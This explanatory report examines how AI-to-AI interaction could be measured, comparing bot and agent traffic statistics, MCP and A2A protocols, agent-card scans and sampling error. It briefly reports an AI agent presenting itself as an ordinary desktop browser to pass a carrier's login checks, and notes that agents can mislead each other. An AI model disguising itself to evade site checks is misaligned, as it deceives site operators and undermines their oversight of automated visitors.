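# Measuring how much AI-to-AI interaction happens in deployed systems

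## What counts as AI-to-AI interaction, and in what unit

An AI-to-AI interaction occurs when one AI system takes in another's output and acts on it. For example, a person's shopping assistant queries a shop's chatbot about whether a boot runs small, then orders a larger size based on the answer. Or an AI coding tool proposes a change to some software, and another company's AI tool reviews it. Exchanges like these now happen outside laboratories, but nobody publishes a total. The figures that seem closest mostly count other things, such as automated website visits, software downloads, or firms that say they have "agents".

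The missing total matters most to people who study how AI systems fail when they interact. Three failures would be alarming in a hundred exchanges but barely notable in a billion. Exposure is the number of occasions on which a given kind of failure could have occurred. Any estimate of it depends on which exchanges qualify as AI-to-AI and what counts as a single exchange.

### Agents, crawlers and bots

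An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT) to work toward a goal someone gave it. It takes actions over several steps, such as browsing, calling tools or writing code. A shop's chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent by this definition, but it is an AI system, so an agent that questions it and uses the answer is taking part in an AI-to-AI interaction.

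A crawler is a program that collects web pages in bulk for a search engine or for training a model. It does not work on a task for a particular user, and it does not necessarily use a language model while it runs, even if an AI company owns it. Bot traffic is the broadest term and covers all automated requests to websites, with or without AI, including those from crawlers, price scrapers and monitors that check whether a site is up. Agentic traffic, in the strict sense, means visits by AI agents that browse or act on a site for a particular person.

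News coverage conflates automated traffic with AI traffic. In mid-2026 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites, reported that bots were making more webpage requests than people, with 57.5% of the total in June according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware called this "agentic traffic" in its headline, but the figure covered bots of every kind. The difference can be large. PPC Land reported that in 2025 AI bots made 4.2% of page requests on Cloudflare's network, other automated systems 47.9% and people 43.5%, so more than nine in ten automated requests carried no AI label. PPC Land thinks the mix has shifted considerably since then, so the 2025 ratio can't be assumed to hold for 2026.

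### What sits at each end of an MCP call and an A2A call

Two standards carry much of what people think of as agent traffic. AI applications use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call external tools and data sources, and agents use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to find other agents and give them tasks. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, calls the MCP link vertical because it runs from an agent down to its tools, and the A2A link horizontal because it runs between peers.

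A weather query in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* is an example of the vertical kind. The AI application connects to a server, a program that offers tools or data, and requests a list of its tools. The list includes a tool for current weather, with a description and the inputs it needs. The language model selects that tool, and the application sends it the inputs "San Francisco" and "imperial". The server returns a line of text reporting 68°F, partly cloudy skies and a light wind from the west. Only one AI system takes part, because the server looks up the weather without using AI.

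An MCP call normally counts as agent-to-tool contact, unless the tool has an AI system inside it. Suppose a server offers "contract review", passes each contract to its own agent and returns that agent's opinion. The calling agent would still see only a name, a description and some text, as it would with a tool that contained no AI, but one AI would now be acting on another's output. MCP had a feature called sampling that let a server use the calling application's language model, and these requests were visible in the messages between them. MCP's maintainers deprecated sampling in the version dated 28 July 2026 and now advise developers of new servers to connect directly to a model provider. Those connections run outside MCP, so someone who logs MCP calls has no direct way to know how many of the tools use a model. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* also allows for an agent offering some of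 its skills as MCP resources, which would make the count even less certain.

The A2A Project illustrates a horizontal exchange with a car repair shop staffed by agents. A mechanic agent uses MCP to read fault codes from a scanner and look up a procedure in a manual. To get a part, it uses A2A to ask a supplier's agent whether part 12345 is in stock for a 2018 Toyota Camry. The supplier's agent replies, and an order may follow.

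Before the mechanic agent can send that question, it needs to know what the supplier's agent does and how to reach it. An A2A agent publishes this information in an agent card, a file at a fixed web address. The mechanic agent fetches the card, logs in by whatever method the card specifies, and sends a message. The supplier's agent may answer at once. For longer work, it opens a task, which has an identifying number and moves through a series of states. The task can pause while the supplier's agent requests more information, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, stresses that each agent is opaque to the other: the caller gets the card, the task number and the states, but never learns which model, tools or memory the other agent uses.

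An A2A call does not necessarily have an AI at both ends. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines the calling side as "an application or agent", so the caller may be ordinary software, and in the repair shop example the customer who reports a rattling noise may be a person typing. The receiving side is supposed to be an agent, but Lotfi and colleagues point out that agents assert their own skills on their agent cards and that the protocol has no mechanism for verifying them. At best, a log of A2A calls therefore shows that the receiver is an AI, but not whether the caller is.

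### Six narrowing questions

The available statistics make more sense against a sequence of questions, each of which discards part of what the one before it let through.

1. Is the request automated?
2. Is an AI model behind it?
3. Is it acting for a particular person?
4. Is there an AI at the other end?
5. Do the two AI systems come from different vendors?
6. Does either act on what the other said?

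A price scraper with no model in it is automated, but its visits do not count as AI-to-AI interaction. When an AI agent reads a shop's ordinary product pages for its user, the visit does not count either, because the other end is only a web server. This is true even if a language model wrote those pages last year, because the model is not responding to the visitor. This last rule is a convention, and someone who worries about AI-written text feeding other AI systems could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. But so much online text is AI-written that a looser rule would count a large part of all agent browsing as AI-to-AI interaction.

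The questions run roughly from what is easy to observe to what is hard, and they are not a strict definition. Two of them exclude cases that are still AI-to-AI interactions. One excludes a manufacturer's purchasing agent that queries a supplier's agent every night, because it acts for a company rather than a particular person. The other excludes two agents from the same vendor, though they can mislead each other just as agents from different vendors can. The definition itself requires an AI at each end, with one acting on the other's output.

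Whether the receiving system acted on a message is the hardest thing to establish. A log may record that the message arrived but not whether the system did anything because of it. Code review is an unusually good case because an AI reviewer that comments on an AI's code has already acted on it, whether or not the author then changes the code.

Answering all six questions takes more than one method. Website logs help to distinguish automation from people and, less easily, agents from crawlers. Internet scans for agent cards find systems that could be the other party in an exchange, while public code repositories often name both parties. Surveys of firms are mainly useful for the question about the mixing of vendors.

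### Four meanings of "different"

Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) notes that companies build agents on different models, platforms and tools. Two agents can therefore share a model but run on different platforms, so a statistic about "different" agents needs to specify whether they differ in model, platform or tools.

The first possible unit is the product. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) calls a review same-product if one named product both wrote and reviewed the code, and cross-product otherwise. Of the agent-written contributions it identified, 8.8% received an AI review and 1.6% received one from another product. The company is a stricter unit. Google offers both Jules, which writes code, and Gemini Code Assist, which reviews it, so a Gemini Code Assist review of Jules's code is cross-product but not cross-company.

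Agents from different products and companies can run on the same underlying model. Cursor, a coding product, has let its users choose among models from several companies. If Cursor writes code with one of Anthropic's Claude models and the code goes to Anthropic's own Claude Code for review, the same model could be writing and reviewing it, with the same blind spots. Agents that share a product, company and model can still have different operators, the organisations that run them. A buyer and a seller, for example, may each deploy a copy of the same agent to haggle for them, and the two copies then work for parties with opposed interests. Someone worried about shared errors needs to know the model, while someone worried about conflict or deception needs to know the operator. Public records tend to show product names, which don't reliably identify either.

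Interactions also differ in how the two systems came into contact. Some agents work together inside one system because a developer arranged it. The blog post *A2A vs MCP* describes a hypothetical legal agent, finance agent and writing agent that produce a business document together, and notes that if all three are in one codebase, they can call each other as ordinary functions, without a protocol. There may be very many of these exchanges, and nobody outside the firm would see them. At the other extreme, agents meet without any prior arrangement, as when a shopping agent contacts the chatbot of a shop it has never dealt with.

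Much of the AI-to-AI interaction that companies now announce crosses company lines but is arranged in advance. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Tencent's WeChat is integrating with Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, over A2A, so that a user can start messages and calls through the assistant. The foundation hosts A2A and has an interest in its success, and it gives no figures for volume. If its account is accurate, this is a cross-vendor exchange, but one the two companies planned. The use of an agent card doesn't prove that two agents connected without prior arrangement either. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) explains that a calling agent may get a card's address from a registry or find the card at the standard location, but that an operator may also have typed the address in.

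### One task, several units

Even after two researchers agree on which exchanges qualify, they can report very different shares, because they divide by different things.

Traffic companies usually count requests. A request is one message from a program to a server, and opening a single web page can produce dozens of them, for the text, images and scripts. The bot share depends on which requests are counted. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) used Cloudflare's public data to put bots at 35.2% of all web traffic in June 2026, well below their share of page requests that month. This is probably because a person's browser loads all the images and scripts, while many bots skip them. Requests are also a poor measure of attention. Tom's Hardware points out that people are still the web's main users by total time spent, but streaming and scrolling generate far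 fewer rapid page requests than automated agents do.

Request counts are also misleading in agent protocols, because the same delegation can produce very different counts. If one agent gives another a twenty-minute research job over A2A and checks on progress every ten seconds, it sends about 120 status requests. If the calling agent instead registers an address for notifications, it receives perhaps four.

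A session, meaning a run of requests by one visitor on one occasion, is closer to what most people would call an interaction, but an analyst has to reconstruct it. The Model Context Protocol has no built-in sessions, so a server that keeps a shopping basket, for example, has to issue a basket number that the model must send back with each later call. An analyst without these numbers sees only unconnected calls. Visitors are also hard to count, because one agent working from many cloud computers can look like many visitors, while agents acting for different users can share an address and look like a single visitor.

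Other units count published endpoints, code contributions or firms instead of traffic. A published endpoint is an address at which an agent offers to receive work. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 agent cards, which shows how many agents were on offer but not how much they were used. Any of them might handle a million tasks a day or none. The record of a code contribution, which GitHub calls a pull request, often identifies both the author and the reviewer, but each contribution counts once whether the reviewer left one remark or fifty. Counting firms loses even more detail, because a company that tried out two agents for a week counts the same as one that runs its whole supply chain on them.

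An invented example shows how much the results can differ. A woman asks her agent to buy waterproof boots. The agent makes 40 page requests in a single session on one shop's website. It also has one exchange with the shop's chatbot, which tells it that the boots run small, so it buys a larger size. On the same day, nine people visit the site and open ten pages each, and a crawler collects 870 pages in one run. The page counts exclude images and scripts. They also exclude the chat message, which travels as one background request, as messages in chat windows usually do.

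| Unit | AI-to-AI share of the boot purchase | AI-to-AI share of the shop's day |
|---|---|---|
| Page request | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0 of 1,000 (0%) |
| Request of any kind | 1 of 41 (2.4%) | 1 of 1,001 (0.1%) |
| Session | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Firm | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

A scan for agent cards would find nothing here because the chatbot does not publish one. A traffic company could accurately report that 91% of the shop's page requests that day came from bots, but almost all of those requests would have come from the crawler.

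The shares can also change while the amount of AI-to-AI contact stays the same. If next year's version of the agent finds the boots in ten pages instead of 40, the AI-to-AI share of its requests rises from 2.4% to 9%, even though it still sends only one question to one chatbot.

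## Counting AI agents' visits to websites

In the boot example, nine visitors were known to be people, one a crawler and one an agent. A real shop has to work this out from the requests that reach its server. The security and analytics companies that publish most of the figures on agent traffic do the same for many sites. They use four kinds of evidence: the name a visitor gives, its network address, a cryptographic signature, and the behaviour of its browser. Each kind misses some agents, and most also wrongly identify some other visitors as agents.

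### How a site decides that a visitor is an agent

When a program requests a web page, it also sends a user-agent string, a short text meant to identify the program. Chrome on a Windows laptop sends one string, and OpenAI's training crawler sends another that contains the name GPTBot. Counting these names is easy, and it works well for crawlers whose owners want sites to recognise them. But the sender writes the string, so a program can use another program's name.

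Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) describes an extreme case that the security company Cequence found in October 2026. In one week, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent. All of them were failed sign-in attempts by attackers testing stolen passwords in bulk. That week, Cequence found about two-thirds as many visits from real agents across all five industries it examined combined. Pooling the two and counting by name would have given a total made up of about 60% attack traffic.

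Impersonation distorts counts of crawler visits much less than counts of agent visits. DataDome, which sells bot detection, counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's main crawler and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT gives when it fetches a page for someone. Yet even for PerplexityBot, which had the highest rate of impersonation, only about 2.4% of requests were fake. The share is small because crawlers make so many real requests. Agents make far fewer, so fake requests from a single attack can far outnumber the real ones.

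Counting agents by name can also lead to the opposite error, where an agent is counted as a person because it identifies itself as an ordinary browser. Cequence found an agent identifying itself as a desktop browser on a large telecom carrier's website, the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent in September. Within three weeks, this traffic grew from roughly 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, passed the carrier's extra login checks, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. According to Help Net Security, a browser update exposed it. The carrier's human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while the share of the agent's traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours, as happens when one operator updates a whole fleet of browsers.

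Network addresses help with the first error. If a request carries the name GPTBot, the site can check whether it came from an address that OpenAI uses. This exposes impostors, but it doesn't help with visitors that claim to be ordinary browsers. For those, the site can check whether the address belongs to a data centre. This would catch Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, which uses a browser on a virtual machine in the cloud. In a sample of Muse's requests, 99.3% came from cloud and content-delivery networks, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*. But the test would also catch any price scraper that runs in a data centre, and it would miss an agent like Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, which works inside a person's own browser and so normally shares that person's address.

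A signature is much harder to fake. Under Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator signs each request with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which the site uses to check the signature. A valid signature is strong evidence of who sent the request, but an unsigned request may still come from that agent. Search Engine Journal reports that Muse's signatures moved from a key directory at meta.com to one at muse.ai between 7 and 9 November 2026. On 10 November, half of Muse's requests on DataDome's network carried no signature, and sites that accepted only the meta.com keys could not verify the rest. A count of signed requests that day would have missed at least half of the requests from Muse, the largest agent on the web.

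Websites can also try to identify agents by their behaviour. A script on the page can record how the pointer moves, how quickly clicks follow each other and which features the browser has. Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026) points out that an operator can suppress or imitate these signals, and that requests sent straight to a site's data services may bypass the script. Behavioural tests also sometimes mistake people for bots. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems mistakenly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic.

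When agents are rare, even a low false-positive rate can badly distort a count of them. Suppose that 200 of a site's 100,000 visitors are agents, and a detector finds half of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other visitors. It reports 100 real agents and about 100 false ones. The total is about right, but half of the visitors counted aren't agents. With slightly more false positives, the total would be too high as well. Companies combine detection methods. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) uses behaviour, user-agent strings and, where available, integration with the publisher's own systems. Search Engine Journal notes that the company doesn't say what share of Muse's traffic it identified by each method.

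### Why the estimates run from 57% to 0.2%

The largest figure in circulation is Cloudflare's, reported by PPC Land: bots made 57.4% of requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure, in the week to 5 June 2026. Cloudflare's *Bot vs. Human* defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) wrongly described the figure as covering only systems that search the web for chatbot users, and wrongly called it a share of "all web traffic". Cloudflare encouraged the confusion of bots with AI agents. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post on Cloudflare's blog by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, says that "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold" and cites as evidence that more than half of traffic is now non-human.

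June 2026 may not have been a turning point even for bots. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) found that non-AI bots alone made half of HTML requests at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people. People therefore made about 43%, almost the same as the 42.6% that Cloudflare reported for June 2026. Their share had risen to 47% by 2 December 2025, but bots of all kinds together still made more requests. Unless Cloudflare has since changed how it classifies visitors, bots were already making most page requests about seventeen months before the June 2026 report.

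Most crawling with an identified purpose is not done for a particular user. Weiss and colleagues report that, of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify in June 2026, 52% were for AI training and over 36% came from crawlers with several purposes. That leaves less than 12% for everything else, including single-purpose search crawling. PPC Land gives training crawlers 50.6% "of the total" and search crawlers 10.7%. The total must be crawler requests rather than all page requests, because the two shares add up to more than the 57.4% of page requests that came from bots.

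The bot share is lower when requests for images, scripts and data are also counted. TechnologyChecker puts it at 33.2% of all requests on Cloudflare's network in the second quarter of 2026 and 35.5% in the third. Fastly (2025), which also delivers websites' content, reports 29% for the third quarter of 2025, and the share across DataDome's customers was about 26.5% in the year to June 2026. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* reports a much higher figure, 53%, from the security company Thales. These companies serve different sites and classify visitors differently, so it is unsurprising that their figures vary.

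Removing the bots unrelated to AI makes a bigger difference, because it leaves only the 4.2% of page requests already mentioned. That figure is an average for 2025, and the share ranged from 2.4% in April to 6.4% in June, according to Belson. It also excludes Googlebot, which made another 4.5% of requests and collects pages both for Google's search engine and for training its models. Including Googlebot roughly doubles the AI share.

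HUMAN Security divides AI-driven traffic into training crawlers, scrapers (which fetch current information for AI products) and agents. TechRadar's *'AI-driven traffic is the fastest-growing category of internet traffic'* lists their shares as 67.5%, 31.9% and 1.7%, which add up to 101.1% because they cover different periods. According to the original report, HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), the first two shares are for the whole of 2025 and the third is for December alone. In December, the split was 74% crawlers, 24% scrapers and 1.7% agents. Over the full year, crawlers and scrapers leave only about 0.6% for agents.

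The 1.7% depends heavily on how HUMAN Security defines an agent. When someone asks ChatGPT a question and it fetches a few pages to answer, HUMAN Security classes the visits as scraping, although they serve a particular person. Counting all scrapers as agents would have raised the December share to about 26%. Cloudflare puts such visits in a separate category, "user action". Belson found that this category grew more than 21-fold between January and early December 2025. Crawling for training was 32 times as large at its peak.

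DataDome's headline number has the same problem on a larger scale. Help Net Security reports that the company recorded nearly 25 billion requests from what it calls AI agents in the third quarter of 2026, but half came from two Meta crawlers. DataDome's narrower category, agentic browsers, includes Muse and ChatGPT's cloud browser and made 58.2 million requests in September. That is roughly 0.7% of the quarter's monthly average of about 8.3 billion AI requests.

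These figures are all shares of requests. The best source for a share of visitors is *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026), a post by an analytics consultant who runs a detection service called Telltale Bot. In the 30 days to 28 November 2026, the service recorded 9.8 million visitors to its customers' sites. It classed 44% as bots and 0.2% as agents, meaning assistants that browse and can act for a person. Excluding bots, agents were 0.35% of visitors, or about one in 300. Telltale Bot detects only visitors whose browsers run JavaScript, the code that makes pages interactive, so it doesn't count chatbots that fetch only a page's text.

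| Share | Source and period | What it counts | Out of what | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57.4% | Cloudflare, in PPC Land, week to 5 June 2026 | All bots | HTML page requests | |
| 35.5% | Cloudflare, in TechnologyChecker, third quarter of 2026 | All bots | Requests of every kind | Images, scripts and data join the denominator |
| 4.2% | Cloudflare, in Belson, average for 2025 | AI bots except Googlebot | HTML page requests | Bots without AI leave the numerator; only pages count again |
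| 1.7% | HUMAN Security, December 2025 | Agents | AI-driven traffic | Crawlers and scrapers leave the numerator; people and other bots leave the denominator |
| About 0.7% | DataDome, in Help Net Security, September 2026 | Agentic browsers | AI requests in an average month of the quarter | A different network, nine months later |
| 0.2% | Packer, 30 days to 28 November 2026 | Agents | Visitors with JavaScript | People and other bots return to the denominator; visitors replace requests |

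Every row can be right because no two measure the same thing. For example, the 1.7% is a share of AI traffic, while the 0.2% is a share of all traffic. To compare them, we can assume that HUMAN Security's December split also held on Cloudflare's network. Agents would then have made 1.7% of 4.2%, or about 0.07%, of HTML requests at the end of 2025. With scrapers included, the share would have been about 1.1%. These estimates are rough because they combine data from two companies with different customers and classification rules, and the 4.2% may leave out agents that pass for ordinary browsers. Still, no plausible version of the calculation comes close to 57%.

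Packer also checked his result against data from Microsoft Clarity, a service that records how visitors use websites. The data covered 5.2 million agent sessions on 230,511 sites and apps, or about 23 for each. If an average site in that sample had 10,000 sessions a month, agents would account for about 0.25% of them. If it had 50,000, the share would be about 0.05%. The comparison makes 0.2% plausible but doesn't confirm it, because Microsoft didn't publish the average and Packer had to guess. Clarity's data also ended on 9 September, before Muse was fully available, and covered only agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

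The choice of unit also changes what agents appear to be doing. In Clarity's data, a quarter of agent sessions reached a checkout. In HUMAN Security's figures for October 2026, only 1.9% of agent requests went to checkout and payment pages. The two figures are compatible because an agent may load a dozen product pages before it opens one checkout page. Neither figure measures how often agents bought anything, since, as Search Engine Journal points out, a request to a checkout page doesn't mean an order followed.

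### Growth from a small base

The most quoted growth figure is HUMAN Security's 7,851% rise in agent traffic in 2025, to about 80 times its earlier volume. The company warns that 2024 volumes "started from a very low base". Several of the main products didn't exist then. PPC Land notes, for instance, that Perplexity's agentic browser Comet came out in July 2025.

Other figures in the same report show how little traffic this growth added. If all AI-driven traffic in January 2025 is counted as 100 units, about 90 came from training crawlers and 10 from scrapers. By December the total was 287 units, with about 212 from crawlers, 69 from scrapers and 5 from agents. So crawlers added about 122 units and agents about 5, although crawler traffic grew by only 136%. The 7,851% growth of agents and the 597% growth of scrapers cover different periods, though Osmonbekov describes them as "over the same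 stretch". The scraper figure runs from January to December 2025, while the agent figure compares one year with the year before.

Agent traffic grew unevenly in 2026, so a forecast would have depended heavily on which months it used. Traffic from Comet and OpenAI's Atlas browser, then the two largest sources, fell by 6.8% and 9.2% in May, according to PPC Land. HUMAN Security recorded a 14.8% rise in total agent traffic in June and a decline in July. Traffic rose 27% in August to a new record.

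Then Meta launched Muse. Search Engine Journal reports that HUMAN Security counted about eight times as many agent requests in October as in August, and 2.6 times as many as in September. Muse made 59% of October's requests, up 19 percentage points from September. If August's total is set at 100, September's is about 308 and October's is 800. Muse made about 123 of September's requests and 472 of October's, so requests from all other agents rose about threefold, from 100 to 185 to 328. They might have risen more without Muse, since some of its users may have switched from other agents. Comet's traffic fell by about 30% over the same two months.

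DataDome's figures show the same effect on another network. Agentic-browser requests rose from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September. Without Muse, the September total would have been 38.7 million, a third lower. Muse became fully available on 22 September, so most of its requests that month came in the last nine days.

Some measured growth in agent traffic may come from better detection, as companies learn to recognise agents whose visits they previously counted as human. OpenAI's coding agent Codex first appeared in HUMAN Security's August figures, with 7.3% of agent traffic. HUMAN Security links this to OpenAI's decision to close Atlas that month. That may be the whole explanation, but the published totals don't separate new traffic from newly recognised traffic.

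Agent traffic still grew fast without the biggest newcomer, tripling in two months. Packer also reports that Clarity saw agent sessions grow by 88% over three weeks, before Muse arrived. He is unsure what to make of this growth, and compares extrapolating from such early data to predicting a toddler's height from a newborn's growth rate. It is safer to conclude that agent traffic can change several-fold within a season, so a figure for its share is nearly useless without the month it was measured.

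### How many visitors a count needs

If someone could draw visitors at random from the whole web and classify each one correctly, the sample needed would be modest. The standard formula is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where n is the number of visitors, p the share expected, e the margin of error, and z a number set by the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). For a share of 0.2% and a margin of 0.05 percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.002 × 0.998 / 0.0005², or about 30,700 visitors. In 95 out of 100 such samples, the estimate would fall between roughly 0.15% and 0.25%. Packer's 9.8 million visitors are over 300 times as many, and if he had drawn them at random the margin would be about 0.003 points.

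But the visitors come in clusters, one for each site that has installed the detector, rather than at random from across the web, and sites differ a great deal. A travel agency may get many agents and a local newspaper hardly any. The second thousand visitors to the newspaper mostly repeat what the first thousand showed, so they add much less information than a thousand visitors to a new site.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the required sample size. It equals 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of visitors taken from each site and ρ (rho) measures how alike visitors to the same site are. In a hypothetical but not extreme case, agent shares vary between sites with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, as large as the average share, which makes ρ about 0.002. With 1,000 visitors from each site, the design effect is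 then about 3, and the same margin requires roughly 92,000 visitors from 92 sites.

Recording more visitors per site soon stops reducing the margin of error. Under the same assumptions, a study with fewer than 62 sites can't reach a margin of 0.05 percentage points even if it records every visitor they ever receive. With 40 sites of equal size, the margin stays above 0.06 points. Packer's service has "a few dozen customers" with hundreds of web domains, and two domains of one customer may well attract similar visitors. His true margin is therefore probably several hundredths of a point, and wider still if a few big sites supply most of the visitors. That is small enough to support his main finding, that agents were well under 1% of visitors, but too large to support a claim that they had risen from 0.20% to 0.23%.

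### Whose websites are in the samples

A larger sample doesn't correct for bias in which sites are included. Cloudflare has by far the largest sample, with more than 20% of the web behind its network, but it covers only sites whose owners chose its services. Packer thinks that both his customers and Cloudflare's lean towards sites with bot problems, and that the true bot shares are probably a little lower than measured. DataDome's reports draw on different sets of customers, with more than 400 enterprises in DataDome (2026) and more than 75,000 customer sites in its annual security report. HUMAN Security uses a subset of the organisations it protects, and states that its data doesn't represent the whole internet.

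For agents, the mix of industries probably matters more than the number of attacks. Online shops received about 60% of the agent requests HUMAN Security saw in October, and travel sites came second. A detection company with many retail customers will find more agents than one that serves universities or town councils, though both will be right about their own customers. Estimating a share for the whole web would require weighting each industry by its real share of traffic, which none of these reports does.

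Large or fast-growing counts also help these companies sell their products. DataDome, HUMAN Security and Packer sell tools that detect bots or agents, and Cloudflare is preparing a service that lets sites charge automated visitors. This is a reason to check definitions, particularly where "AI agent" includes training crawlers, but it doesn't necessarily mean the counts are inflated. Packer's low figure is somewhat more credible because it doesn't help his business, and he himself calls it a "weird headline" for someone who sells agent detection. That reasoning doesn't apply to his 44% figure for bots, which is better for business.

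### What answered the agent

All the counts in this section show that an AI visited a site, but not what responded to it. The response usually comes from a simple system. In October, 85% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security recorded went to product and search pages, which many sites produce without a language model. Some sites do use one to run the search box or write a reply on the spot, but the visitor counts are the same either way.

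In DataDome's sample of Muse's traffic, 8.9% of requests went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms, and 81% of those went to forms, Help Net Security reports. So about 7% of the sampled requests involved a form. A customer-service form may go to a person, a database or an AI system that drafts the reply, and only the last could make the exchange AI-to-AI. Researchers can sometimes infer from other evidence where the form went. They can't use Cloudflare's best-known chart for this, because it counts only requests for HTML pages, and a message to a shop's chatbot normally isn't one.

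## Scanning the internet for published agents and tool servers

Website logs show visits from agents, but not how many AI systems are available to answer them. Researchers can look for those systems by scanning millions of hosts for A2A agent cards. The cards have a fixed path, so a program can request that path on each host and keep any card it returns.

### From a list of hosts to a count of cards

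A scan has five steps: choose a list of hosts, request the card from each, discard false replies, check the format of what remains, and remove duplicates. The choices at each step can change the count.

For their November 2026 study, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took their hosts from a March 2026 index by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages. They extracted 36.1 million registered domains, the part of a web address that an owner registers, without department or service prefixes. They found 310 valid cards, or about 8.6 per million domains.

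Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, used a much narrower list. He tried every host named in APIs.io, a catalogue of the interfaces (APIs) that let outside software use a company's service. The list included developer portals, documentation sites and MCP servers as well as main websites. After he removed duplicates, 22,341 hosts remained, of which 20,185 answered, and 65 providers had an agent card. That is 0.32% of the hosts that answered. Lane reports 0.29% of reachable hosts, but he divided by all the hosts he tried.

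A change in the file's name complicates the second step. Ghumare notes that version 0.3 of A2A, released on 30 July 2025, renamed the file from agent.json to agent-card.json. Agents set up before then and not updated since will still use the old name. Lane requested both names and found 15 of his 65 cards only under the old one. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe only the new name and don't report trying the old one. If their domains had the same proportion of cards under the old name as Lane's, they would have missed about 90, though most of those would probably have failed their format check.

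False replies are a bigger danger in a large scan. Many websites respond to a request for a missing page with their home page and a success code. If 1% of the 36.1 million domains did this, a scanner that counted every successful reply would report 361,000 false cards along with the 310 real ones. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore discarded error pages and unrelated data files. A scanner can also be too strict. specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a guide for publishers, warns that some clients reject a card if the server labels it as plain text. A scanner with the same rule would miss cards that other clients can read.

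The total depends on whether a scan counts hosts, providers or unique cards. A company that puts the same card on its website, developer portal and documentation site adds three to a count of hosts but one to a count of providers. Lane reports providers, while Guirao Aguilera and colleagues report unique cards. Both counts can be lower than the number of agents, because a company may run twenty agents on one host and the standard address holds only one card.

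### Why one rate is several hundred times the other

Lane's 65 cards come to about 2,900 per million hosts, roughly 340 times the rate in the larger scan. Most of the gap comes from which hosts each scan covered. APIs.io lists companies that already offer their services to other people's software, and they have an obvious reason to want agents as customers. A list of 36.1 million domains is bound to be mostly small-business sites, personal sites and the like, which have nothing for an agent to call.

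The two rates are easy to reconcile. If 20,000 of the 36.1 million domains belonged to companies like those in APIs.io and published cards at Lane's rate, they would account for 58 of the 310 cards. The other 252 cards would be spread over about 36 million domains, at seven per million.

The other differences between the scans are too small to explain the gap. Ignoring the old address would lower Lane's rate by about a quarter. He also counted cards with a faulty format, but even if only ten of his 65 had passed the November study's check, his rate would still have been over 50 times the study's.

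Lane's rate of 0.29% describes companies with APIs and can't be applied to the web as a whole. At that rate, the 36.1 million domains would have had about 105,000 cards.

### Which version each validator checked

Lane also reports that only 10 of the 65 cards passed every check, while 14 had minor omissions and 41 failed a structural requirement. He says he checked them against version 1.0.0 of A2A, but the faults he lists suggest otherwise. For example, he faults cards for using a field called supportedInterfaces instead of additionalInterfaces. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list supportedInterfaces among the eight fields that version 1.0 requires, and specification.website lists the same eight.

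Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* shows the agent card format in versions 0.3 and 1.0. In version 0.3, the agent's address and the protocol version are separate top-level fields. Version 1.0 moves both into supportedInterfaces, a list with one entry for each way of connecting to the agent. Quarkus, an open-source Java project, confirms that this list replaced three older fields, including additionalInterfaces.

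| What the card specifies | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Where to send work | url, at the top level | url, inside each entry of supportedInterfaces |
| Protocol version | protocolVersion, at the top level | protocolVersion, inside each entry of supportedInterfaces |
| Preferred way to connect | preferredTransport | First entry of supportedInterfaces |
| Other ways to connect | additionalInterfaces | Later entries of supportedInterfaces |

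Lane also treats a missing top-level url or protocolVersion as a fault, and one of the ten cards that passed his validator uses preferredTransport, which version 1.0 dropped. His validator therefore applied something close to the version 0.3 rules. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues applied version 1.0 and required all eight fields, so a card written correctly for only one version would pass one check and fail the other.

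The same mismatch can stop a working agent. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a test in which a version 0.3 client contacted a version 1.0 server. The client fetched the card but rejected it because it had no top-level url.

Lane's validator was not necessarily wrong about all 41 failures. A card written purely for version 1.0 has no top-level url, and only eight of the 65 cards lacked one, so at most eight were correct version 1.0 cards of that kind. The low number is consistent with the timing of A2A's JavaScript developer kit, which according to Ghumare had no general release for version 1.0 until 22 July 2026, a week before Lane published his results.

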